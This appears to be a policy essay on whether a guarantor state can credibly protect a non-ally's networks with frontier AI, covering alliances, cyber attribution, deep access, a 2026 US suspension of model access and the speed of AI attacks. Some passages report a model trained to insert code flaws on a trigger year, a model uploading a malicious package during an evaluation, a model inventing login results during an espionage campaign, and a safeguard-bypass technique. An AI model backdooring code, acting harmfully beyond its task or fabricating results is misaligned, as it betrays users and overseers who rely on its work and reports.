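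The Asian puzzle has other possible explanations. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia*, points to a norm against collective defense among Asian states. *We need allies and collective security*, a paper from the Australian National University, starts from the patron's fear that its clients will drag it into a war. In its account, clients reassure the patron by committing themselves to collective security, which is a costly signal. Hatch (2021), in *European integration, Asian subordination*, combines identity with power. The Americas are also difficult for the identity account to explain, because the United States signed a multilateral defense pact with Latin American countries in 1947 although its officials hardly regarded Latin Americans as equals.

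NATO's survival is some evidence that a shared identity helps hold an alliance together. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, called NATO "a disappearing thing" after the Soviet threat had gone, but it has since grown from 16 members to 32. Realists can reply that the members kept it as a hedge against Russia, and that explanation has looked fairly convincing since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

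To separate the two explanations, we need cases where identity and interest conflict. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and it remained one until 1974. The allies wanted it as a member because the Azores were useful for moving troops across the Atlantic. Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974, and so did Turkey after several coups. Interest was evidently enough for these governments to get a promise of defense and keep it. In 1961 India seized Goa and Portugal's other territories on the Indian coast, but these lay outside the area the North Atlantic Treaty covers. Nobody attacked the three countries inside that area, so we don't know whether the other allies would have fought for them.

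Japan is the more useful case for AI assurances. Risse treats its alliance with the United States as an anomaly because the two militaries work closely together despite a weaker sense of common identity than in NATO. The alliance was also deeply controversial in Japan during the Cold War, yet it has lasted, which suggests that a one-way promise can survive with little sense of common identity.

The United States has also fought for states that were not its allies. It had no defense treaty with South Korea when the North invaded in 1950. Hemmer and Katzenstein report that Secretary of State Dean Acheson supported the war mainly to show the new European allies that American promises were credible. South Korea may therefore have benefited from American identification with Europeans rather than with South Koreans.

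Kuwait was a monarchy whose ruler had suspended parliament, and it had no defense treaty with the United States. After Iraq invaded it in August 1990, the United States sent about half a million troops, led a coalition of more than 30 countries and drove the Iraqis out by the end of February 1991. Oil and the danger to Saudi Arabia explain most of the American response. But a week before the invasion, the American ambassador had told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. With no American promise to defend Kuwait on record, he could believe that nobody would intervene, and Kuwait was occupied for almost seven months.

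Finland had the opposite problem when the Soviet Union attacked it in November 1939. Swedes felt close to the Finns, and thousands of them volunteered to fight. The Swedish government sent weapons and supplies but kept its army out, and it refused to let British and French troops cross its territory to help Finland. It judged that joining the war would endanger Sweden.

Since 2022, identity and interest have both favored supporting Ukraine, so the case is weak evidence about which matters more. Together they led other countries to give Ukraine a great deal of money, weapons and intelligence, but no NATO member sent troops to fight a nuclear power. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. It saw both Ukraine and the American interest differently from the previous administration, though Russia was no less dangerous than before.

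States have therefore sent armies to rescue countries with which they shared an interest but no identity, while the Finns got sympathy and supplies. The realists seem to have the stronger case about when states will fight. Still, governments have to decide what their interests are, and identity affects that decision when the stakes are moderate, as they are in most cyberattacks.

### What voters say about defending other countries

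Surveys can vary one feature of a situation while holding the rest fixed, which history rarely allows. In *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support*, Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023) asked more than 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries about an imaginary Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden. They told some respondents that the target had joined NATO and others that it had not. On average, 45 percent wanted their country to defend the target when it was outside NATO, compared with 74 percent when it was a member. The increase was at least 23 percentage points in every country surveyed.

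The results also allow a rough comparison between the effect of a formal promise and that of everything else that makes people care about a country. Outside NATO, 53 to 55 percent of voters supported defending Finland and Sweden, compared with 36 to 38 percent for Bosnia and Georgia. This gap of about 17 points reflects more than identity, since Finland and Sweden are also richer, better armed and easier to defend. Membership raised support for Bosnia and Georgia by 32 to 33 points, to about 70 percent, which is higher than support for Finland and Sweden outside the alliance.

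This is good news for a recipient with few natural allies, because a promise seems able to make up for much of the missing affinity. Tomz and colleagues think voters may support keeping a promise because they worry about their country's reputation or feel a moral duty. *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks 2021) had earlier linked the effect among Americans to loyalty and moral obligation. An AI assurance could create such a duty too if voters had heard of it, but an agreement about computing power might not be as well known as NATO.

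Voters also have to value the arrangement. The effect was 35 points among those who strongly agreed that their country's NATO membership was a good thing, and it shrank as enthusiasm fell. The guarantor's voters may have little enthusiasm for a recipient that offers only restraint, not protection.

Other experiments broadly support the finding that a promise matters. The University of Georgia's *Defense treaties affect support of military action* describes two surveys of more than 1,500 people each, in which respondents who learned of the American treaty with South Korea were more willing to defend that country. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally* (2026) describes an experiment in which a formal alliance increased support for intervening even though the victim was unnamed and respondents had little to identify with.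 According to Charles University, the increase was smaller in non-Western countries outside NATO, possibly because people in China and India were more willing to intervene even without an alliance.

Support also depends on the guarantor's domestic politics. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports four experiments in which American voters backed South Korea even at the risk of casualties or economic costs. But Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats, and cues that appealed to party identity shifted opinion considerably. Party may be the identity that matters most to a voter, and a party leader who turns against a recipient could persuade many voters to do the same.

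The threat matters too. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked people in 16 NATO countries whether their own country should use force if Russia got into a serious conflict with a neighboring ally. A median of 38 percent said it should and 50 percent said it should not. Tomz and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the war. But the war probably had some effect, and the community of values was much the same in both years.

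More recent polls suggest that Americans and Europeans no longer feel the same way about the alliance. YouGov found that 63 to 66 percent of Americans thought the United States should agree to help its allies, depending on whether the poll first asked about the war in Ukraine or in Iran. In late 2024 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that only about a fifth of people in the EU countries it polled saw the United States as an ally, while about half saw it as a necessary partner. A year later, before the Greenland dispute peaked, about 16 percent saw it as an ally.

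European governments have stayed in NATO regardless, so they evidently believe they can rely on a partner that few of their citizens call an ally. People also risk little by calling a country an ally in a survey, and governments have often failed to keep their promises to allies in war.

### Believing another state's account of an attack

A shared alliance identity matters more in cyber defense than after an invasion, because the victim of a cyberattack often cannot see who attacked it. An intelligence agency may know because it has broken into the attacker's network, but publishing the proof would help the attacker find the intrusion. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures but withheld part of its evidence to protect its sources. Several independent experts were unconvinced. The next month *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence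 had been inside North Korean networks for years.

Allies often accept each other's attributions of cyberattacks without seeing all the evidence. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Denmark, Canada, Australia and others backed them within about a day. NATO as a whole is more careful. It tends to acknowledge what individual members have concluded, which expresses support without endorsing the evidence. It did this in 2025 with members' conclusions about Russian military intelligence.

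Close partners also share secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2014, according to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence gained access to a Russian hacking group's network and passed what it saw to the Americans. A state that learns of such access, or of an unpatched software flaw, could exploit or leak it, so the state that shares the secret has to trust its partner's intentions and competence.

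Allies sometimes keep working together even after that trust turns out to be misplaced. In 2017 someone published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). North Korean hackers built one of them into WannaCry, a program that disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The British government blamed North Korea and kept working closely with the NSA. A non-ally would probably be less forgiving if a tool lost by its guarantor had disrupted its hospitals.

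Shared identity does not explain all of this. The closest cooperation is in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of the Second World War. It leaves out most NATO members but includes New Zealand, even though the United States suspended its defense obligations to that country in 1986 over a dispute about nuclear ships. The five countries share a language and much of their history, but they also have decades of practice checking one another's work.

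Allies also remember mistakes. In 2003 France and Germany did not accept the American case that Iraq's weapons justified a war, and the weapons turned out not to exist. In early 2022 the United States correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but several European governments doubted the warning, partly because the United States had been wrong about Iraq.

### When a non-ally has to take the guarantor's word

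Suppose an attack cuts off power in the capital of a country that has an AI assurance from a guarantor but is not its ally. The guarantor publicly blames a neighboring state but will not show its evidence. The recipient's own investigators had estimated a 40 percent chance that the neighbor was responsible. Their other suspects are a criminal gang and a runaway AI agent from one of the guarantor's companies.

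If the neighbor is guilty, assume that the guarantor would accuse it 95 percent of the time. How much the accusation is worth then depends on how often the guarantor would accuse the neighbor wrongly. A close ally with a long record of sharing evidence might put that figure at 5 percent. The chance that the neighbor did it rises to

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 93 percent

A non-ally has reason to be more suspicious. The guarantor might want to hide an accident at its own company, or to turn the recipient against a neighbor that is friendly with a rival. If the recipient puts the rate of false accusations at 40 percent, the same announcement raises the chance that the neighbor is guilty only to 61 percent. If the recipient then joined in retaliation, it would have a 39 percent chance of punishing an innocent neighbor.

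The guarantor could also mislead by saying nothing. If it doesn't want to honor a positive assurance, it has a reason to blame criminals instead of a state, or to call the evidence inconclusive. If only the guarantor can establish who carried out an attack, it controls whether its promise applies.

Findings from several states can make up for some of the missing trust. Suppose two more states accuse the neighbor, and the recipient considers each as unreliable as the guarantor. If the states reached their conclusions independently, the chance of guilt rises to 79 percent with two accusers and 90 percent with three, almost as high as with one trusted ally. But if the other two only repeat what the guarantor told them, it stays at 61 percent. The recipient should therefore prefer findings from states with their own sources and different interests. Agreement between the United States and China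 would be much stronger evidence than agreement between the United States and Britain.

Another option is a joint technical team, in which the recipient's engineers could examine the malicious code and the records of the attack with the guarantor's engineers and see for themselves how the intruder got in. This would expose careless or invented claims. It would help less in establishing who ordered the attack, because that evidence is usually in the attacker's systems. The guarantor could show such evidence in confidence to a few of the recipient's officials, but those officials would have to be able to judge it.

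The investigation into Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, shows how much a joint team can do to convince a non-ally. Malaysia took part alongside the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine. When the team named four suspects in 2019, three of them Russians, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed the accusation as politically motivated. Malaysia's membership of the team had not persuaded him, but it meant that Malaysian investigators had seen the evidence and a later government could rely on them.

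A promise to help restore power and other services does not require anyone to establish who was responsible for the damage, provided that it covers any serious attack or accident. The recipient then needs to trust the guarantor's account of who was responsible mainly when deciding whether to punish someone, and the assurance could leave that decision to the recipient.

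## Protection that requires access to the recipient's systems

The fifth premise of the argument from NATO is that members can accept help against a cyberattack and still run their own networks. This describes today's cyber assistance fairly well. An AI system that defended a country would probably need much deeper access to that country's networks, and whoever controlled the system could misuse that access.

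### How states help one another now

Sharing intelligence is the least intrusive form of help. One government warns another that hackers are exploiting a certain flaw, or passes on a sample of their software, and the recipient searches its own networks for signs of the same attack. NATO also keeps rapid reaction teams on standby to send to allies that request them, and in 2023 it set up a scheme to give allies remote help. The ally under attack decides whether to ask for help and whom to let into its systems.

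US Cyber Command, the US military's headquarters for cyberspace operations, goes further with its "hunt forward" missions. Its *Cyber 101* describes them as strictly defensive operations conducted only at a partner's invitation. An American team travels to the country, sits beside local staff and searches for intruders, malicious software and weaknesses. The host chooses which networks the team may search, according to a command release quoted in Cold War Daily's *With ‘hunt forward’ ops, democracies strike back* (2022). The missions are temporary. One in Lithuania, which ended in 2022, lasted about three months.

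Cyber Command sent out about five teams in 2018, according to MeriTalk (2024). Its commander told a Senate committee in April 2026 that it had deployed teams more than a hundred times to over 30 countries and carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025 alone (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Zambia, which has no defense treaty with the United States, hosted an earlier team, so non-allies can get this kind of help too. Britain now sends similar teams to countries in Europe and Asia, again only with the host's agreement, according to ITPro's *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals*.

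The visiting team gets information in return. An American general quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* said that the whole point was to "learn something on someone else's network" and use it to secure American ones. Cyber Command shares what it finds with the host, the FBI, other American agencies and private companies. This seems a fair exchange, and the host can keep the team away from its most sensitive networks, watch what the team does and ask it to leave.

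### What AI-based defense would need

An AI system could look for weaknesses continuously instead of for a few months. To do that well, it would need deep access, meaning standing entry to a state's networks, code or data. Suppose a guarantor offers to protect a recipient's power grid with its best model. The table lists what access the model might need and what the guarantor could do with it.

| What the model needs | How it helps the defense | How the guarantor could misuse it |
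| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code of the grid's software | The model finds flaws before attackers do | It keeps some flaws secret for its own use |
| System privileges | The model installs fixes and shuts out intruders | It installs spyware or shuts down the grid |
| A list of unpatched flaws | Engineers know what to fix first | It has a ready-made plan of attack |
| A connection to a model in the guarantor's territory | The recipient gets a capability it has given up | It reads what the recipient sends, or cuts the connection |

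Companies already accept much of this access. They install security software with high privileges, and they send code to AI models in American data centers. But a model with deep access to a country's most important systems would keep the guarantor's knowledge of them current, whereas a hunt forward team sees a few networks for a limited time and what it learns goes out of date.

The list of unpatched flaws is probably the most sensitive item. A grid operator can't restart its control systems whenever someone finds a flaw, and some industrial equipment runs for years between updates. Until the operator installs the fixes, anyone with the list knows which flaws to exploit. A better model increases this risk at first, because it finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them.

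The recipient could ask for a weaker arrangement, in which its own engineers show the model selected code, review each proposed fix and install it themselves. They would keep control of their systems but respond more slowly to an attack, and the selected code would still go to the guarantor's territory. Deep access gives a guarantor the power to observe, to alter and to withhold, and engineers can limit some of these powers more easily than others.

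### Observing the recipient and its neighbors

Denmark gave the NSA access to communications cables, and the NSA reportedly used that access to spy on the leaders of Denmark's neighbors. Denmark is a hub for undersea cables that carry internet traffic between Scandinavia, mainland Europe and Russia. Its military intelligence service had a long-standing partnership with the NSA to tap them, according to CPH Post's *Denmark allows NSA espionage via Danish cables* (2021). The National reported that the main targets were terrorists, Russia and China.

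In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several other European news organizations reported that the NSA had also used the cables to spy on allied politicians, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and her foreign minister at the time, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. According to NDTV, the NSA could access text messages, telephone calls, searches and chats. The Independent's *US spied on Angela Merkel and other European leaders* reports that the journalists' information came from a secret investigation inside the Danish service, whose management received the findings in 2015. DR had reported in 2020 that Danish ministries were also targets.

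It is unclear whether Denmark authorized the spying on its neighbors, and so helped one ally spy on others, or failed to control what its partner did with the access. DW's *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel* reports that the government knew of its service's involvement by 2015 at the latest, but the public learned of it six years later from journalists. Merkel and French President Emmanuel Macron demanded an explanation, but the matter had little effect on the alliance.

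A recipient of an AI assurance could find itself in Denmark's position. The recipient's networks carry other countries' messages, and its ministries hold other countries' secrets, so its neighbors might object to an arrangement they had no part in negotiating, or stop sharing sensitive information with it.

A company that runs an AI model remotely can also observe its customers. The American developer Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but a government that asked Fable 5 to check the code of its tax system would presumably leave that code with a foreign company for a month, within reach of American courts and agencies. *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), on the Slovak site Info.sk, reported that negotiations over access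 to another Anthropic model, Mythos, still had to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this.

### Altering the systems under protection

A government that buys protection from abroad may not be able to tell that the supplier has weakened it, as happened to customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG. The company sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, including NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that American and West German intelligence agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages.

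AI could make this kind of tampering harder to detect. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A recipient that tested its guarantor's model before signing an agreement might therefore find nothing wrong, even if the model would later leave certain flaws unfixed.

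Deep access is dangerous even if the guarantor is honest. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update did so much damage because the software ran with high privileges. A capable AI model could also take harmful actions of its own. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a misconfigured evaluation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the agency got access to the model just as Anthropic was describing the incident.

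Recipients can partly protect themselves against alteration by having a second model from a different supplier check each fix, testing the fix first on a few unimportant machines, and keeping a way to undo it. These precautions take time and require skilled staff, whom the recipient would have to keep employing even though it had given up frontier AI.

### The suspension of June 2026

The United States used its power to withhold AI models in June 2026, against both allies and rivals. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human experts. The company gave access only to selected organizations, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploited them. About 40 organizations took part at first, and the UK's AI Security Institute was the only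 one outside the United States, according to Info.sk.

European governments wanted access too. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the end of May, but that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would add 150 organizations in about 15 countries.

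A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and made Fable 5, which had stronger ones, available to everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department on June 12 ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models remained available.

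The department cited national security but gave no details in the letter. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its tests showed weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders could check at least part of the claim.

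The order's legal basis was also new. Until then, the department had not treated remote use of software as an export if the customer received no code or technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of the two rules the department relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order imposed the same license requirement on foreigners of every nationality. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

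On June 26 the department let some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so foreign customers, who had no part in the talks, got back a slightly different model.

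*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the conditions from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for current and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

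### How the allies responded

Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Critics said the order weakened the collective defense it was supposed to serve. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

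NATO's leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that allies were frustrated with Washington but did not expect to discuss the matter formally. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said that allies keep topics they don't agree on off the agenda and predicted that they would talk privately instead. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

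ENISA did not get its promised access when the controls ended. Foreign institutions waited through the summer, and the European Commission confirmed only on September 10 that the agency was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. The UK institute, one of the first foreign organizations to test the original Mythos, did not get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use its version only for defense.

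The suspension did limited harm because it lasted less than three weeks and other models remained available. The government seems to have been worried about misuse, and there is no sign that it wanted to extract anything from its allies. The German Marshall Fund finds that years of working together preserved trust between European and American cyber specialists. But a state that relied on one of these models to repel an attack would have lost it within hours, and a future American government could suspend access to win a trade dispute.

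### Promising what a company owns

An AI security assurance is a promise between governments, but private companies own the leading American models. The June episode shows that a government can stop a willing company from serving foreign customers, but not that it can make an unwilling one serve them. US law lets the government put urgent defense orders ahead of a company's other business, but it is unclear whether the government could use that power to make a developer defend a foreign state's networks for years.

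The recipient would therefore need the continued consent of both the government and the company, and either could withdraw it. ENISA, for example, waited while Anthropic and the EU argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the American restrictions then complicated the talks. It is also unclear whether the company or the government decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from ENISA, so a recipient in the same position would not know which of them to hold responsible.

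The EU at least had some leverage. Its AI Act gave it enforceable powers over the most capable general-purpose models in August 2026, and the Commission had said it would use them to seek access if necessary. Companies want to sell to the EU's market of about 450 million people, but a developer could stop doing business in a small state that passed the same law.

A guarantor could make its promise firmer by involving the company from the start. The company could sign a long-term contract with the recipient, and the government could grant an export license in advance, revocable only after a fixed notice period, so that the recipient would at least have time to prepare. The guarantor could also buy the computing power and the right to run the model, and defend the recipient with its own staff. That would remove the company's veto, but the recipient would depend even more on the guarantor's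 government.

### The choice between dependence and proliferation

Giving the recipient the model's weights would prevent another sudden shutdown, but it would also spread the capability that the guarantor wanted to contain. The recipient could run the model on its own computers without sending anything abroad, and nobody could switch it off remotely. But the recipient could also use a model that finds flaws in its own power grid to find flaws in a neighbor's. Engineers with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and so can thieves who copy the weights.

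The recipient might not break its promise by accepting the weights, since using a frontier model is different from developing one. But a strong model could help the recipient develop the next one by writing code, running experiments or generating training data. If the guarantor wants fewer states close to the frontier, handing over the weights works largely against that goal.

If the guarantor keeps the weights, the recipient remains dependent on it, because the guarantor can turn off the protection from its own territory. A guarantor can ease this dilemma in several ways, but none removes it.

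#### Local hosting

The guarantor's model could run in the recipient's country, on secure chips like those Aarne and Petrie describe. The guarantor could not then end the protection by cutting a connection, but physical possession of the chips makes the model easier to steal, so the guarantor would hesitate to send its best one. If the guarantor later stopped supplying updates, the protection would decline over months, which is much better for the recipient than losing it in an afternoon.

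The EU's more modest plan is to have a secure platform for testing advanced models ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. The platform should make developers more willing to grant access, but it would not by itself keep the models available.

#### Several suppliers

A recipient could also use models from more than one company. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on September 3, while it had waited months for Mythos. But OpenAI is American too, and in June it limited the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request.

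To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of cutting off the recipient in a given year for its own reasons. The American government has a separate 10 percent chance of ordering all American companies to do so. With one supplier, the chance that the recipient loses access is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 percent

With two American suppliers, it loses access if the government gives the order, or if both companies independently cut it off:

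0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10.9 percent

A third American supplier would lower the figure only to about 10.1 percent, because the government's order would still affect all of them. But if the second supplier were in another country whose government acted independently and posed the same risks, the chance of losing both would be 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 percent.

That second country is hard to find. China is the obvious candidate, and the German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. But a guarantor might refuse to protect networks that also gave access to a Chinese system. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw a model that the recipient has already downloaded. If published models are good enough to defend the recipient, it needs the guarantor less, but attackers can download them too.

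#### Narrow defensive models

The guarantor could escape the dilemma by handing over the weights of a model that can defend networks but not attack them, if someone could build one, but the line between attack and defense is hard to draw. According to Anthropic, the technique that alarmed the government in June essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. A defender would ask for the same thing, and a flaw that a defender has just found is equally useful to an attacker.

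Narrower tools are more promising. A model that only recognizes known malicious software, spots unusual activity in network logs, or rewrites old code in a safer programming language would be of limited use to an attacker, so a guarantor could give it away permanently. Such tools probably wouldn't stop an attacker with a frontier model, but they would make the attack harder.

Repairs are even better, because a fixed flaw stays fixed even if the guarantor later withdraws its model. A recipient with temporary access to a frontier model should therefore use it to fix as many old flaws as it can. The protection still fades, because engineers keep writing new software and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

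#### A hold on the chip supply chain

The few states that make essential chipmaking equipment could respond to a shutdown by withholding it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German Marshall Fund counts Germany, Japan and South Korea among the other countries crucial to the supply chain. The Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI cannot work without these partners, so they have some influence over the rules as well as the hardware.

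This leverage works slowly, though. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, American AI companies would keep the chips they had and might not run short for a year or more. A recipient that lost its AI defenses during an attack would need help within hours. The threat might deter a guarantor from cutting off access for long, but it would not have restored Fable 5 any sooner for an ally under attack in June. ASML also depends on American components, which the United States could threaten to withhold in return.

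### Whether NATO allies already accept such dependence

Defenders of the analogy can reply that NATO allies have lived with this kind of dependence for decades. European ministries run on American software and cloud services. Several allies fly the F-35 fighter, which needs American spare parts and software updates. Britain draws the missiles for its nuclear weapons from a pool it shares with the United States. On this view, if allies can trust the United States with all this, a recipient could trust it with an AI model.

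This reply shows that the fifth premise is partly wrong about NATO. Allies can accept help in an emergency without giving up control, but they have already given up some control through what they buy. That dependence has not stopped them from relying on the alliance, so an AI assurance does not fail merely because it would make the recipient depend on American technology.

But much of the military equipment that allies have long depended on would keep working for a while if American support ended. If the United States stopped servicing Britain's missiles, Britain could still fire those already aboard its submarines, and it would have time to look for an alternative. F-35s would not stop flying immediately if the supply of parts ended. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to their models on the day the letter arrived. Cloud services can fail just as suddenly, and European governments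 have become more nervous about them too.

NATO members are also free to replace what they depend on. European countries built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the American military controls GPS. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence agency announced it was dropping the American data company Palantir for a French supplier, ChapsVision. Its German counterpart has also replaced Palantir with a European company. The French developer Mistral, which trains its own AI models, has formed a defense alliance with Helsing, a European military technology company.

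These alternatives are often expensive, and some are worse than the American product. But they let an ally reduce its dependence when it loses confidence in the United States, and that possibility gives American companies and officials a reason to treat their customers well. A state that had agreed not to develop frontier AI could still switch to a European or Chinese supplier if one would supply it, but it could not respond to a shutdown by backing its own equivalent, as France and Germany are doing.

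## Attacks that may finish before help is agreed

A state that depends on its guarantor for defense needs help while an attack is still under way. The sixth premise of the argument from NATO is that help can arrive in time. This is reasonable for an invasion, because armies take weeks to assemble and satellites can see them doing it, and a country that holds out for a few days gives its allies time to consult. But a cyberattack may come without warning and do its damage within hours.

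Outside help prevents harm only if

D + A + C + R < H

where D is the time it takes to detect the attack, A the time to attribute it, C the time governments need to consult, R the time to act on their decision, and H the time from the intruder's entry until the harm is done.

The sum depends on the kind of help. Engineers can remove an intruder from a power company's network without knowing who sent it, so A is zero for them, but a government that wants to threaten the attacker must first identify it. Harm also tends to accumulate, so late help may still protect whatever the attacker has not reached.

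H is sometimes long. Iranian hackers were inside an Albanian government network for about 14 months before they destroyed data and disrupted public services in July 2022, according to American investigators. Albania's allies had time to help, but nobody stopped the intruders before they struck. AI could help either side, because attackers can use it to shorten H and defenders can use it to shorten D. It will probably do less to shorten C, the time politicians take to decide.

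### How quickly allies have decided

The hijackers of September 11, 2001 needed less than two hours to carry out their attacks. By NATO's account, the allies invoked Article 5 less than 24 hours later, but only on the condition that someone had directed the attacks from abroad. The North Atlantic Council confirmed on October 2 that this condition had been met, after an American official briefed it on the evidence against al-Qaeda. Even then, as NATO reported at the time, Secretary General Lord Robertson thought it premature to speculate on military action. Two days later Robertson (2001), in *Statement to the Press*, announced eight measures that the allies had agreed on at the United States' request, including closer sharing of intelligence.

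The package came 23 days after the attacks, but this probably overstates how slow the alliance would be in an emergency, because the attacks were over and the United States was planning its own campaign. The allies took only one day to agree in principle, which is the more useful figure, but they did so when sympathy for the victim was at its height and everyone could see what had happened.

Attribution is usually slower in cyberspace. The destructive program NotPetya broke out in Ukraine on June 27, 2017. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that it brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days, but the British and American governments did not do so publicly until February 15, 2018, 233 days after the outbreak. According to *The Washington Post*, the CIA had privately attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence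 by November 2017.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, followed a similar pattern. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on one of the company's networks. The damage spread to Germany, where a manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. American officials told *The Washington Post* within a month that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly accused Russia on May 10, 75 days after the attack.

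Stopping an attack depends on private attribution, because a guarantor can act on a conclusion it keeps secret. Public attribution takes longer, partly because governments want to persuade partners to join them. The newspaper reports show only the latest date by which American intelligence could have reached its conclusions, and it may have reached them much earlier. But even if it identified the Viasat hackers in a tenth of that time, the modems would already have been out of service for almost three days.

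### How quickly AI can attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the company's model Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Extracting information from a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes.

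The campaign succeeded against only a handful of targets. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The attackers were also stealing information, and we can't infer from this how long they would have needed to shut down a power grid. The account is also Anthropic's own. Still, the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days establishing its full extent, while banning accounts and warning victims. Ten days is fast for an investigation, but each stage of the attack took only hours.

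The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how far models can get without human operators in a simulated company network it built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

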